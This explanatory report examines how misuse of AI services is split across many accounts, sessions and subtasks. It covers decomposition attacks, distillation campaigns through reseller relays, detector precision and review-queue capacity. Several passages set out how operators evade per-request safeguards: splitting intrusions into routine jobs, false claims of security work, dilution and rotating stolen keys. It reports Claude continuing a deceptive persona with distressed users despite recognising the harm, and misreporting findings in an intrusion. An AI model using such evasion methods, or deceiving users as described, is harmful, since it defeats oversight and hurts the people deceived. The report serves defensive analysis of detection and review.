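# Misuse of AI Services Spread Across Many Accounts, Sessions and Subtasks: Detection, Rate Limits and Review Capacity

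## How misuse spread over many accounts strains safety review

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell access to large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code. Customers use a chat application or connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API). The providers forbid fraud, cyberattacks, weapons development and similar uses, but many of the safeguards that enforce these rules judge one request or one conversation at a time. An operator, the person or organisation behind a set of accounts, can exploit this by dividing prohibited work into pieces that each look harmless.

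*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people used language models at each step of recruitment to try to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Honest applicants make the same requests every day, so a reviewer can detect the fraud only by looking at many of these requests together. The paper treats the case as decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. But hiring already happens in stages, with a letter one week and an interview the next, so splitting the task need not have taken any cunning or extra effort.

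### Accounts, sessions and the people behind them

An account is the unit to which a provider attaches a login, a payment method and any ban. A session is one conversation or one continuous run of work within an account. An account cluster is a set of accounts that a provider believes one operator controls. The provider can be wrong, so a cluster may include an unrelated person's account or miss many of the operator's.

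Accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. One operator can hold hundreds of accounts, and one account can serve thousands of people, because a company that builds a product on an API sends all its users' requests through its own account. Anthropic lets such companies choose whether to pass along an identifier for each end user. Microsoft's tool for finding abusive end users also depends on the user information that the customer sends. Without identifiers, the AI provider can't distinguish a fraudster using a popular résumé-writing product from the product's other users. A reseller relay, a service that sells access to a model through a pool of accounts it controls, deliberately mixes different users' requests in the same way. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse through stolen company credentials, where someone other than the account's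 honest owner is using it.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. In 2002 John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, published *The Sybil Attack*, about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that do not know one another share storage or work. Such networks keep copies of a file on several machines and trust that most of the machines are honest. One participant who poses as many machines defeats this safeguard. Douceur considered making every identity prove itself by using some resource, such as the computing power needed to solve a puzzle. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still support ten identities. If the network does not test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resources for one identity after another, without limit. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities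 the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic conditions. An AI provider is a central authority of sorts, since it issues the accounts, but it can issue an account without knowing who holds it. If it checks a phone number only at sign-up, the same number may likewise be reused for many accounts in turn.

The idea of judging requests together comes from separate research on image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture but cannot inspect its internals can submit thousands of slightly altered copies and learn from each answer what to alter next. Each copy looks ordinary on its own. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed that the service remember past queries and measure how similar each new one is to the closest earlier ones. A cluster of similar queries suggests an attack.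 Brown and colleagues point to an earlier method, PRADA (2018), which looked for unusual distances between queries as a sign that someone was copying a model. Such methods are called stateful monitoring because they remember earlier requests and judge them together, within one account or across several. They transfer easily to some attacks on language models, such as Anthropic's example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Job fraud is harder to catch this way because its requests are less alike. A cover letter, for example, does not resemble an interview answer.

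### One request, from refusal to ban

The model is the earliest safeguard against misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training the company's model, Claude, to decline help with illegal activities and to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. If a fraudulent applicant asks for a cover letter, the model can base a refusal on anything in the current conversation, including an admission that the name on the letter is false, but normally not on other sessions or accounts. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of this limitation using fifty difficult biosecurity questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% of them when asked directly, but 48% of the innocent-looking sub-questions that a weaker model had derived from them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%. Both models are now old, but better refusal training would not obviously remove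 the cause of this gap, which is that each sub-question contains less evidence of its purpose than the original question did.

Classifiers come next. These are automatic systems that score the request and the answer for signs of harm. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a particular kind of violation. A positive result can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Speed and cost constrain this stage, because the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words) without adding much computation. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, report that online platforms face the same constraint, since running a large model on every post is often too slow and too expensive. Even with more computing power, classifiers could not separate harmful from harmless use when the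 request is identical in both cases. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, who may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Similarly, the classifiers correctly score the cover letter near zero.

After responding, the provider can review stored traffic. Microsoft scores each customer's usage pattern, raising the score for frequent or severe harmful content and for conduct that suggests intent, such as repeated attempts to break the safeguards. To the extent that the score relies on the classifiers, it misses what they miss, so forty cover letters that each score zero still total zero. Sumers and colleagues describe a way around this, in which a language model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens that record what the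 user seemed to want. The system then summarises hundreds of these summaries together, usually for one user, and grades the pattern for potential harm. This should reveal one account requesting forty letters under different names, but not forty accounts requesting one letter each, unless somebody had already linked the accounts.

All this depends on having records of past activity to review. Some business customers buy zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the checks then available to those customers judged each interaction alone, while some serious risks become visible only across several. In June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic began keeping traffic from its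 most advanced models for 30 days. On 1 September it announced an alternative, which it says lets customers keep the data in storage they control while automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. OpenAI had previewed a comparable design in August.

Human review usually starts only after an automated system raises a flag. Flagged accounts and conversations wait in a review queue, and the reviewer may be an AI. Microsoft may sample a flagged customer's traffic and by default has an AI review it first, then people where necessary. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. These reviewers can consider questions that a classifier cannot easily settle, such as whether the user with forty names runs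 a careers service. But they never see the letter if nothing flagged it. Under Anthropic's new scheme, flags can go straight to the customer's own staff, who are well placed to notice a stolen login but cannot see what the same operator does through other companies' accounts.

If a reviewer confirms the violation, the provider warns or bans the user. Microsoft emails the user and, except in severe or recurring cases, typically allows time to explain or fix the problem. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones, but this requires knowing which accounts belong to that user. A banned user can still open another account or go to a competitor.

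Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) put the company's bans at 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The later figure is about 63,000 a day, which makes it very unlikely that a person studied each one. The totals include bans for reasons other than misuse in the ordinary sense, such as signing up from an unsupported country. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. These figures do not give an error rate, because appeals came to only 3.5% of bans. An innocent user may leave without appealing, and a fraudster with thirty spare accounts has little reason to appeal the loss of one.

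### Volume as aim, cover and load

Operators gain different things from volume, and a defence that works against one use of it can be useless or even harmful against another.

Some misuse depends on volume. Someone who wants to train a rival model, for example, may harvest millions of answers from an existing one. Each answer can be harmless by itself, and a reviewer would learn nothing by studying it. Because the harm comes from the total, the natural defence is a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens an account, organisation or account cluster may use in a given time. The level at which the cap applies matters, because an operator can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

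An operator can also use volume to hide misuse, as in the job fraud. The operator may spread the parts of the task over sessions and accounts, or use dilution, mixing harmful requests with many ordinary ones so that the harmful share is small. Rate limits do little here, because the fraud may require only a handful of letters and interview answers a day. Stateful monitoring helps, but if the operator uses several accounts, it requires some way to link them first.

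Review can also reach saturation, when flags arrive faster than anyone can review them and the backlog grows or staff close cases unread. An operator might cause this deliberately, but it can also happen unintentionally. A large campaign that trips a detector generates hundreds of flags, and a poorly designed detector can fill a queue even when there is no attacker. Kath and colleagues describe human reviewers on online platforms as often overwhelmed by the volume of cases. The remedies are to merge the flags from one account cluster into a single case, review the most serious cases first, and raise fewer false flags.

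A provider that wants to catch job fraud spread across many accounts will be inclined to make its detectors more sensitive, for example by flagging every account that asks for both cover letters and interview help. But most of the people it flags will be genuine job seekers.

### Reading a detector's numbers

The numbers in the next three paragraphs are illustrative. Suppose 100,000 accounts ask for help with job applications, and 100 of them belong to fraudsters. The base rate, the share of all accounts or requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. A detector flags 80 of the 100 fraudulent accounts and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 1%, which sounds low.

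Reviewers receive 1,079 flags, of which 80 are correct. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful, is about 7%, and a reviewer clears roughly thirteen honest applicants for each fraudster found. If b is the base rate, t the share of harmful cases that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then precision = tb / (tb + f(1 − b)). If the base rate rose to 1% and the detector stayed the same, precision would rise to about 45%. At the original base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half the flags to be correct.

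AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, and it does not depend on the base rate. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two fraudulent accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraudulent account scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a fraudulent and an honest account, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

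When Brown and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small classifier that anyone can download, it reached an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of refusing) and 0.60 on the pieces of split-up tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the figures to 0.89 and 0.76. Larger classifiers may well do better. Part of the difficulty came from the test, which counted a piece as harmful if it came from a harmful question, even if nothing in the piece's own wording showed this. Brown and colleagues also varied the share of harmful requests and found that precision fell as that share fell. An operator can therefore lower precision by adding ordinary requests to an account, without making any single harmful request harder to recognise.

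## What published reports show about real campaigns

The largest campaigns on record aimed to copy an AI model through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors who do it covertly, through accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through reseller relays. One relay ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests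 with requests from unrelated customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes larger campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for three companies. The table lists these cases and four others, including the one in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The last column gives an interpretation of whether the misuse depends on volume ("aim") or is easier to hide because of volume or splitting ("cover").

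| Campaign | Reported by | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Purpose | Use of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Not stated | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | Train rival models | Aim |
| One relay network | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Not stated | Over 20,000 at once | Not stated | Resell access | Cover (dilution) |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | May–July 2026 | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million | Train rival models, support AI research | Aim |
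| Moonshot | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | May–July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million | Answer its own customers, train models | Aim |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | Not stated | Over 12.1 million | Answer its own customers, train models | Aim |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million | Train models, clean training data | Aim |
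| Xiaomi | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Train models | Aim |
| Dating-app network | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Two weeks in April 2026 | Not stated | About 2.36 million messages | Sell conversations with AI personas posing as people | Aim |
| Relay with a poxvirus customer | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | A few days | 1 | Tens of thousands of messages | Resell access | Cover (dilution) |
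| Fake news in Bangladesh | Anthropic, Sept 2026 | Not stated | 29 | Not stated | Mass-produce political stories | Aim |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic, Nov 2025 | Detected mid-September 2025 | Not stated | Thousands of requests at the peak | Break in and steal data | Cover (decomposition) |

These rows can't be meaningfully added up, because the periods differ and Anthropic variously counts exchanges, requests and messages. Some accounts may also belong in more than one row, because Anthropic found that accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An account cluster that looks like one company's campaign may therefore belong to a relay that controls the accounts and uses them to carry requests from several large customers.

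Even the figures for a single campaign can differ between reports. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a June letter in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September total is five times as high for a period about twice as long. Both can be right if the campaign grew. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell after 1 May, the other 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day over the eight weeks to the end of July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have traced more traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

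The account numbers are harder to reconcile. In September Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, a second pool of unstated size, and a peak day with more than 3,500 accounts in use (roughly 850 exchanges each). The 25,000 in the letter may include every account the campaign ever used. A provider's staff would face a very different task with 3,500 accounts in one day than with 25,000 over six weeks, so anyone planning from these figures should check whether they count accounts used in a day or over a whole campaign.

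Anthropic says that distillation campaigns stand out for their huge volume in a few areas, their repetitive prompts and their focus on whatever is most useful for training. But some of the traffic it described in September probably lacked the repetition. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its own Kimi models to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar with selected requests from people using outside coding tools. One of the Kimi customers was an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, who could not have known that Claude was involved. A reviewer reading this engineer's requests would have found genuine work and live passwords belonging to several companies, but no sign of a campaign.

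### The dating-app network

A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. It advertised the apps as fully human, but about three of every four profiles that users saw were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 people talking to them. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of at most 94 per person. Each conversation counted against a quota, which users refilled with coins they bought in the app. The studio also hired real people for jobs that Claude could not do, such as live video calls, to keep users from becoming suspicious.

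The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the false advertising nor the payments appeared in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Other companies' models suggested replies for the hired workers and made profile pictures, so none of the AI providers could see the whole operation in its own records.

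Summaries of many conversations, like those Sumers and colleagues produce, might have shown one set of instructions being used for thousands of personas. That would be a good reason to investigate, but an honest companion app could produce the same pattern. To establish the deception, an investigator would also need to see the app's advertising and payment screens, which the AI provider's logs don't include.

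Anthropic traced the vast majority of the network's accounts to Chinese relays, and says it often disrupts such accounts through broader checks for account abuse. A provider could therefore have shut down much of this network without knowing what it was for. But because Anthropic understood the fraud, it could share its findings with Apple and Google, whose stores distributed the apps.

### One account, more than a dozen customers

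Another of Anthropic's cases began with a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The application described work with live viruses at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory. The account used to draft it was a reseller relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer produced the application in about an hour, and Claude contributed the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistical plan.

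Anthropic's biological classifiers did not block this work, and it is not obvious that they should have. The researchers wanted to find viral genes that suppress an animal's immune defences, and the proposal confirmed that deleting one such gene weakens the virus in mice. The same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's ability to suppress those defences. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic described the people in its biology cases as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. The customer's covert access to Claude was the clearer violation.

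A monitor that summarizes an account's whole history could easily miss an hour of virology among tens of thousands of messages. If it assumes one person per account, it could also combine one customer's virology with another's chemistry and infer a plan that nobody had. Before judging the requests together, the provider has to work out that the account is a relay and then try to separate its customers. In this case, the account's logins offered better clues than its conversations, because its operators had used some of the same proxies as a banned account farm.

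In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus, including its transmissibility. Investigators then discovered a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform normally sent their requests through a zero data retention service, so there was little content to review. Its developers used ordinary resold accounts for their own programming, and those accounts helped investigators learn how the platform worked.

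### An intrusion in routine steps

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that relied on splitting the work into subtasks. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

The operators built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude do programming work on its own. The program divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Security staff do the same jobs when they test their employers' systems, and the operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm. The program tracked progress and combined results across sessions, so no agent needed information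 about the overall purpose. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times per campaign.

Each job looked plausible, but the requests came too fast to look like a person's work. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A slower campaign using the same jobs might have lasted longer. Speed has also become a weaker sign of misuse since 2025, because many honest programmers now leave several agents running at once.

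Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data, but still spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. The case is good evidence that operators split work into harmless-looking steps, but because the company does not give the number of accounts, it is poor evidence about how they spread those steps over accounts. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

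By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every class of actor it investigated was dividing work among AI agents. One group in Hunan, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations and had a lead agent assign reconnaissance work to many others. Publicly available attack software now automates much of this division. Honest users' agents also divide their work, so division alone is not a sign of misuse.

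### Logs from the criminals' own machines

In all the cases so far, a provider noticed suspicious activity. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the technology company Cisco, published a study based instead on prompt logs, which coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on the computers that run them. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed the logs in the study online.

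Talos found that people split risky work across sessions and files, which it considered an effective way around safeguards. Its best example is Hephaestus, a toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 sets of instructions for different stages of an attack. No single agent had the full objective. Talos found little or no evidence that the models resisted. It concluded that the operators had compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

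Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* makes splitting its headline finding, but the Talos study lists it as one method among several. Most of the time, people claimed to have permission and the model complied. This suggests that many criminals don't yet need to split tasks, and may do so more if models become less likely to accept such claims. Refusals were inconsistent. One person asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the model objected only after providing a basic version. Another person was firmly refused and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

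It is difficult to tell how far these findings generalise. Talos calls its collection significant but does not give the total number of people, logs or sessions, and it chose its examples to show the range of what it found. The evidence also varied by case. A bulk-email operation left five sessions, and a Brazilian security tester left 64. A Chinese-speaking operator left only two, but they contained more than 4,200 actions by the AI. For a French-speaking thief of passwords and access keys, Talos recovered instruction files and output but no conversations. In a cryptocurrency-mining case it had conversations, but they did not directly link the AI to the mining tools. Talos judged that one person was probably a legitimate researcher looking for security flaws in return for rewards, and it could not decide whether some others were legitimate.

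The Talos sample over-represents people careless enough to expose their logs, and it covers coding tools, so it contains little about romance scams or distillation. Talos also counts sessions and actions rather than accounts, so the study does not show how many accounts each person used. However, these logs did not depend on a provider's detectors. Anthropic's espionage case and the Talos study miss different things, but both contain intrusions split into innocuous jobs, so the pattern is unlikely to be merely a product of what Anthropic looks for.

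### Campaigns that needed few accounts

A few accounts can support a large operation. Anthropic found one Claude account behind a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X, and Claude helped to build the software that ran them. Anthropic could ban the Claude account but not the X accounts. Four Claude accounts produced material for Russian state media, and three served Iranian propaganda institutions. The Next Web describes one subscriber in Mali who used Claude to build a system for monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards.

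The Bangladeshi case in the table is somewhere in between. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection and get around usage limits, using a program that requested headlines, stories and image descriptions in fixed batches. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. At 15 headlines and 3 stories per batch, that is about a hundred batches, or three or four per account, which nobody would notice in a single account. The fixed format should be easier to find, and Anthropic has since built detection around the operation's patterns.

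Other operators use stolen access instead of opening accounts. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist rotated among the keys, so the malicious requests arrived mixed with those of the keys' owners. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) summarises a Google report from September about a group that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. This supports Anthropic's account of a market in stolen access, though it does not show how the buyers divide their requests. Checks on new customers would not stop people who use stolen credentials, because the real customers signed up honestly.

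OpenAI's reports describe many small groups of accounts, often without giving a number. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes one case in which "a small set of accounts", probably in China, asked for information about Americans and federal buildings and for guidance on face-swapping software. OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), attributes the promotion of a supposed expert institute to "a cluster" of accounts.

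The requests in these cases may not resemble the final product. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it creating campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier trained to recognise propaganda could miss such reports, but an investigator may learn a great deal from them. For example, users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their group's security precautions.

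In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described attacks on hotel Wi-Fi users. Anthropic says a Russian group it had caught using Claude employed the same method. Microsoft's account helps confirm that the attacks happened, but it does not show how the group used its Claude accounts.

OpenAI has reported small groups and Anthropic industrial ones, but this difference may owe more to what each company chooses to publish than to whom it faces. OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own tracker of such attacks in 2026. Operators also move between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

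### How far to trust the reports

Threat reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic states that its September cases are not typical and that it selected the most notable and novel. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that, by OpenAI's count, the company has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since 2024. Such numbers are small compared with ordinary enforcement. Even the 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba letter equal only about 0.2% of the 11.4 million that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026.

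Which campaigns appear in published reports also depends on how easy they are to detect. A campaign that sends millions of similar requests or works at inhuman speed is easier to find than one that makes ten varied requests a week. An operator who splits a task well enough may never appear in a report, so the reported cases may make splitting look clumsier than it is. Information from outside the AI company can partly correct this bias. The case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about a group in Cambodia, began with a lead from WhatsApp, whose staff could see a different part of the scam.

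Published figures can be wrong as well. When Anthropic announced the espionage case, its web summary gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. The original figure was at least hundreds of times too high, and outsiders had no logs to check it against. News reports that repeat a company's figures do not confirm them, since they usually rely on the same announcement.

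Anthropic has its own interests in the distillation dispute. The campaigns help competitors imitate a product it sells. Anthropic also supports US export controls on advanced chips, and in February it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the June letter went to the two leaders of the Senate Banking Committee ahead of a hearing on AI, and Osmonbekov (2026) connects the dispute with Anthropic's planned stock market listing. These interests give Anthropic a reason to publish the largest totals it can defend, though they don't make the figures false. OpenAI also benefits from presenting ChatGPT as a tool that detects more scams than it assists.

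The companies that Anthropic named have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*), and TechInformed found no public response from them. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. Tian Feng, the expert quoted in that article, called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude.

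*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce who called similar charges from the US government groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry spoke on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its longer report, so it was not answering that report's details. Its defence of distillation also mostly doesn't address the accusation of fake identities and stolen cards. Fortune (2026) presents the dispute as part of a long debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins, but a provider can act against a network of false accounts without settling that debate.

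Anthropic's claim that large relays exist is almost certainly true. Google describes the trade in stolen credentials that can supply them, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes proxy services that record their users' requests and sell the logs. Outsiders can be less confident that a given relay's traffic came from the developer Anthropic named. In February Anthropic cited matching network addresses, request metadata that pointed to particular staff and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. This is the right sort of evidence, but Anthropic has published too little of it for others to repeat the analysis.

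### Has anyone overloaded a review queue on purpose?

None of these reports documents an operator deliberately overloading a review queue. Anthropic describes operators who spread their traffic over many accounts, mixed it with ordinary requests and replaced accounts after bans. These tactics help an operator avoid flags or keep operating after being flagged, whereas someone trying to overload reviewers would want to attract as many flags as possible. The closest case in Anthropic's September report is an AI developer's experiment with more than twelve thousand requests, most of which failed. It could have created a lot of work for reviewers, but its purpose was to find out which requests would succeed.

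The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no one has deliberately flooded a review queue. The reports do not give backlogs or review times, and a provider whose queue had overflowed would have good reason not to disclose it. A deliberate flood might also look to reviewers much like a careless campaign. Alibaba's campaign used 3,500 accounts on its busiest day, and one flag per account would have sent reviewers 3,500 cases.

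## Calculating how much a review team can handle

At ten minutes per case, 3,500 extra cases take about 583 hours to review, or a week's work for nearly twenty people. A team can absorb them only if it has enough spare time. To calculate that, a manager needs to know how many flags arrive, how long each takes to review, how many reviewers there are, and how many hours a week each reviewer spends on cases rather than on training, meetings and breaks.

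Utilisation is the hours of work arriving divided by the hours the team has available. At 90%, reviewers are idle for a tenth of the time, but this doesn't necessarily mean the team is overstaffed, because flags arrive unevenly, some cases take much longer than others, and idle time can't be saved for busier periods. In queueing theory, if one reviewer's cases arrive independently at random and vary widely in length (strictly, the lengths follow an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is su / (1 − u), where s is the average review time and u is the utilisation. As u approaches 1, waits lengthen sharply even though the reviewer still has some free time. Above 1, there is no stable average, and the backlog grows each week by the difference between the hours of work arriving and the hours available.

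A team sharing one queue does better, because each new case goes to whoever is free. The waits in this table are illustrative and assume ten-minute reviews.

| Utilisation | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with 60 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 30 seconds |
| 95% | 3.2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 16.5 hours | 15 minutes |

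A provider that sends every biology case to one virologist therefore has to keep a far larger share of that person's time free than of the general team's. The waits calculated for sixty reviewers are also too short, because the calculation assumes that flags arrive independently, when one campaign can set off hundreds at once. The time needed to clear such a batch is its size divided by the team's spare capacity.

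### Ten million accounts and sixty reviewers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are harmful, and each week a detector flags 80% of them and 0.1% of the harmless accounts. Reviewers then receive 800 true flags and 9,999 false ones, a precision of about 7%. At ten minutes each, these cases take 1,800 hours. If a reviewer has 30 productive hours a week, the provider needs 60 reviewers.

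Sixty reviewers are too few in practice. They can clear 10,800 cases a week and 10,799 arrive, so a batch of 1,000 extra flags would take them 1,000 weeks to work off. Sixty-six reviewers would do it in a little under one week.

Reviewers would spend nearly all their time on false flags. Halving the false-positive rate would free about 28 reviewers, while catching 90% of harmful accounts instead of 80% would add only 100 flags, or 17 hours of work. The detector may flag many of the same honest people every week, since their habits don't change. The provider could exempt an account for a few months after a reviewer clears it. However, an operator who behaved oddly but harmlessly at first would get the same exemption, so it should lapse if the account's behaviour changes.

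Now an operator opens another 5,000 harmful accounts, and the detector flags 80% of them. The extra 4,000 flags bring the weekly total to 14,799, which is 37% more than the team can clear. After four weeks the backlog is about 16,000 cases, and a new flag waits roughly ten days for review. A team of 66 would have a smaller backlog, but if the operator stopped after four weeks, that team would still need almost eleven more weeks to catch up. Precision rises from 7% to 32% because the new flags are all correct, so a manager who watched only precision would think that things were going well.

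If the provider recognises the 4,000 flagged accounts as one cluster, it can investigate them as one case. Even if that case took 40 hours, it would replace 667 hours of separate ten-minute reviews. The operator would also gain much less by opening another 5,000 accounts.

Assuming that every case takes ten minutes understates the work created by an increase in true flags. Suppose that a reviewer can dismiss a false flag in five minutes but needs an hour to confirm real misuse. The ordinary week then takes 1,633 hours, slightly less than before, but the 4,000 additional true flags take 4,000 hours, enough to occupy 133 more reviewers. A provider should time confirmed and dismissed cases separately before deciding how much slack it needs.

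### Overload in comparable queues

The volunteers and employees who maintain curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices, have documented almost month by month how security reports overloaded them. Outsiders report possible flaws, and the team has to decide which are real. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a comfortable load of three or four reports a week for a security team of seven, with someone usually replying within an hour.

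AI tools then made reports much easier to write. On 1 February 2026 the project ended its cash rewards because so many submissions were junk. The junk mostly stopped, but Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the new rate of reports at about double that of 2025, with 15 to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities and many others identifying ordinary bugs. By May, more than one report a day was arriving. The team accepted no reports in July, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), and moved its next release back two weeks to deal with whatever had piled up by August. Stenberg's weekly newsletter of 24 October reported a run of days with about ten new reports each.

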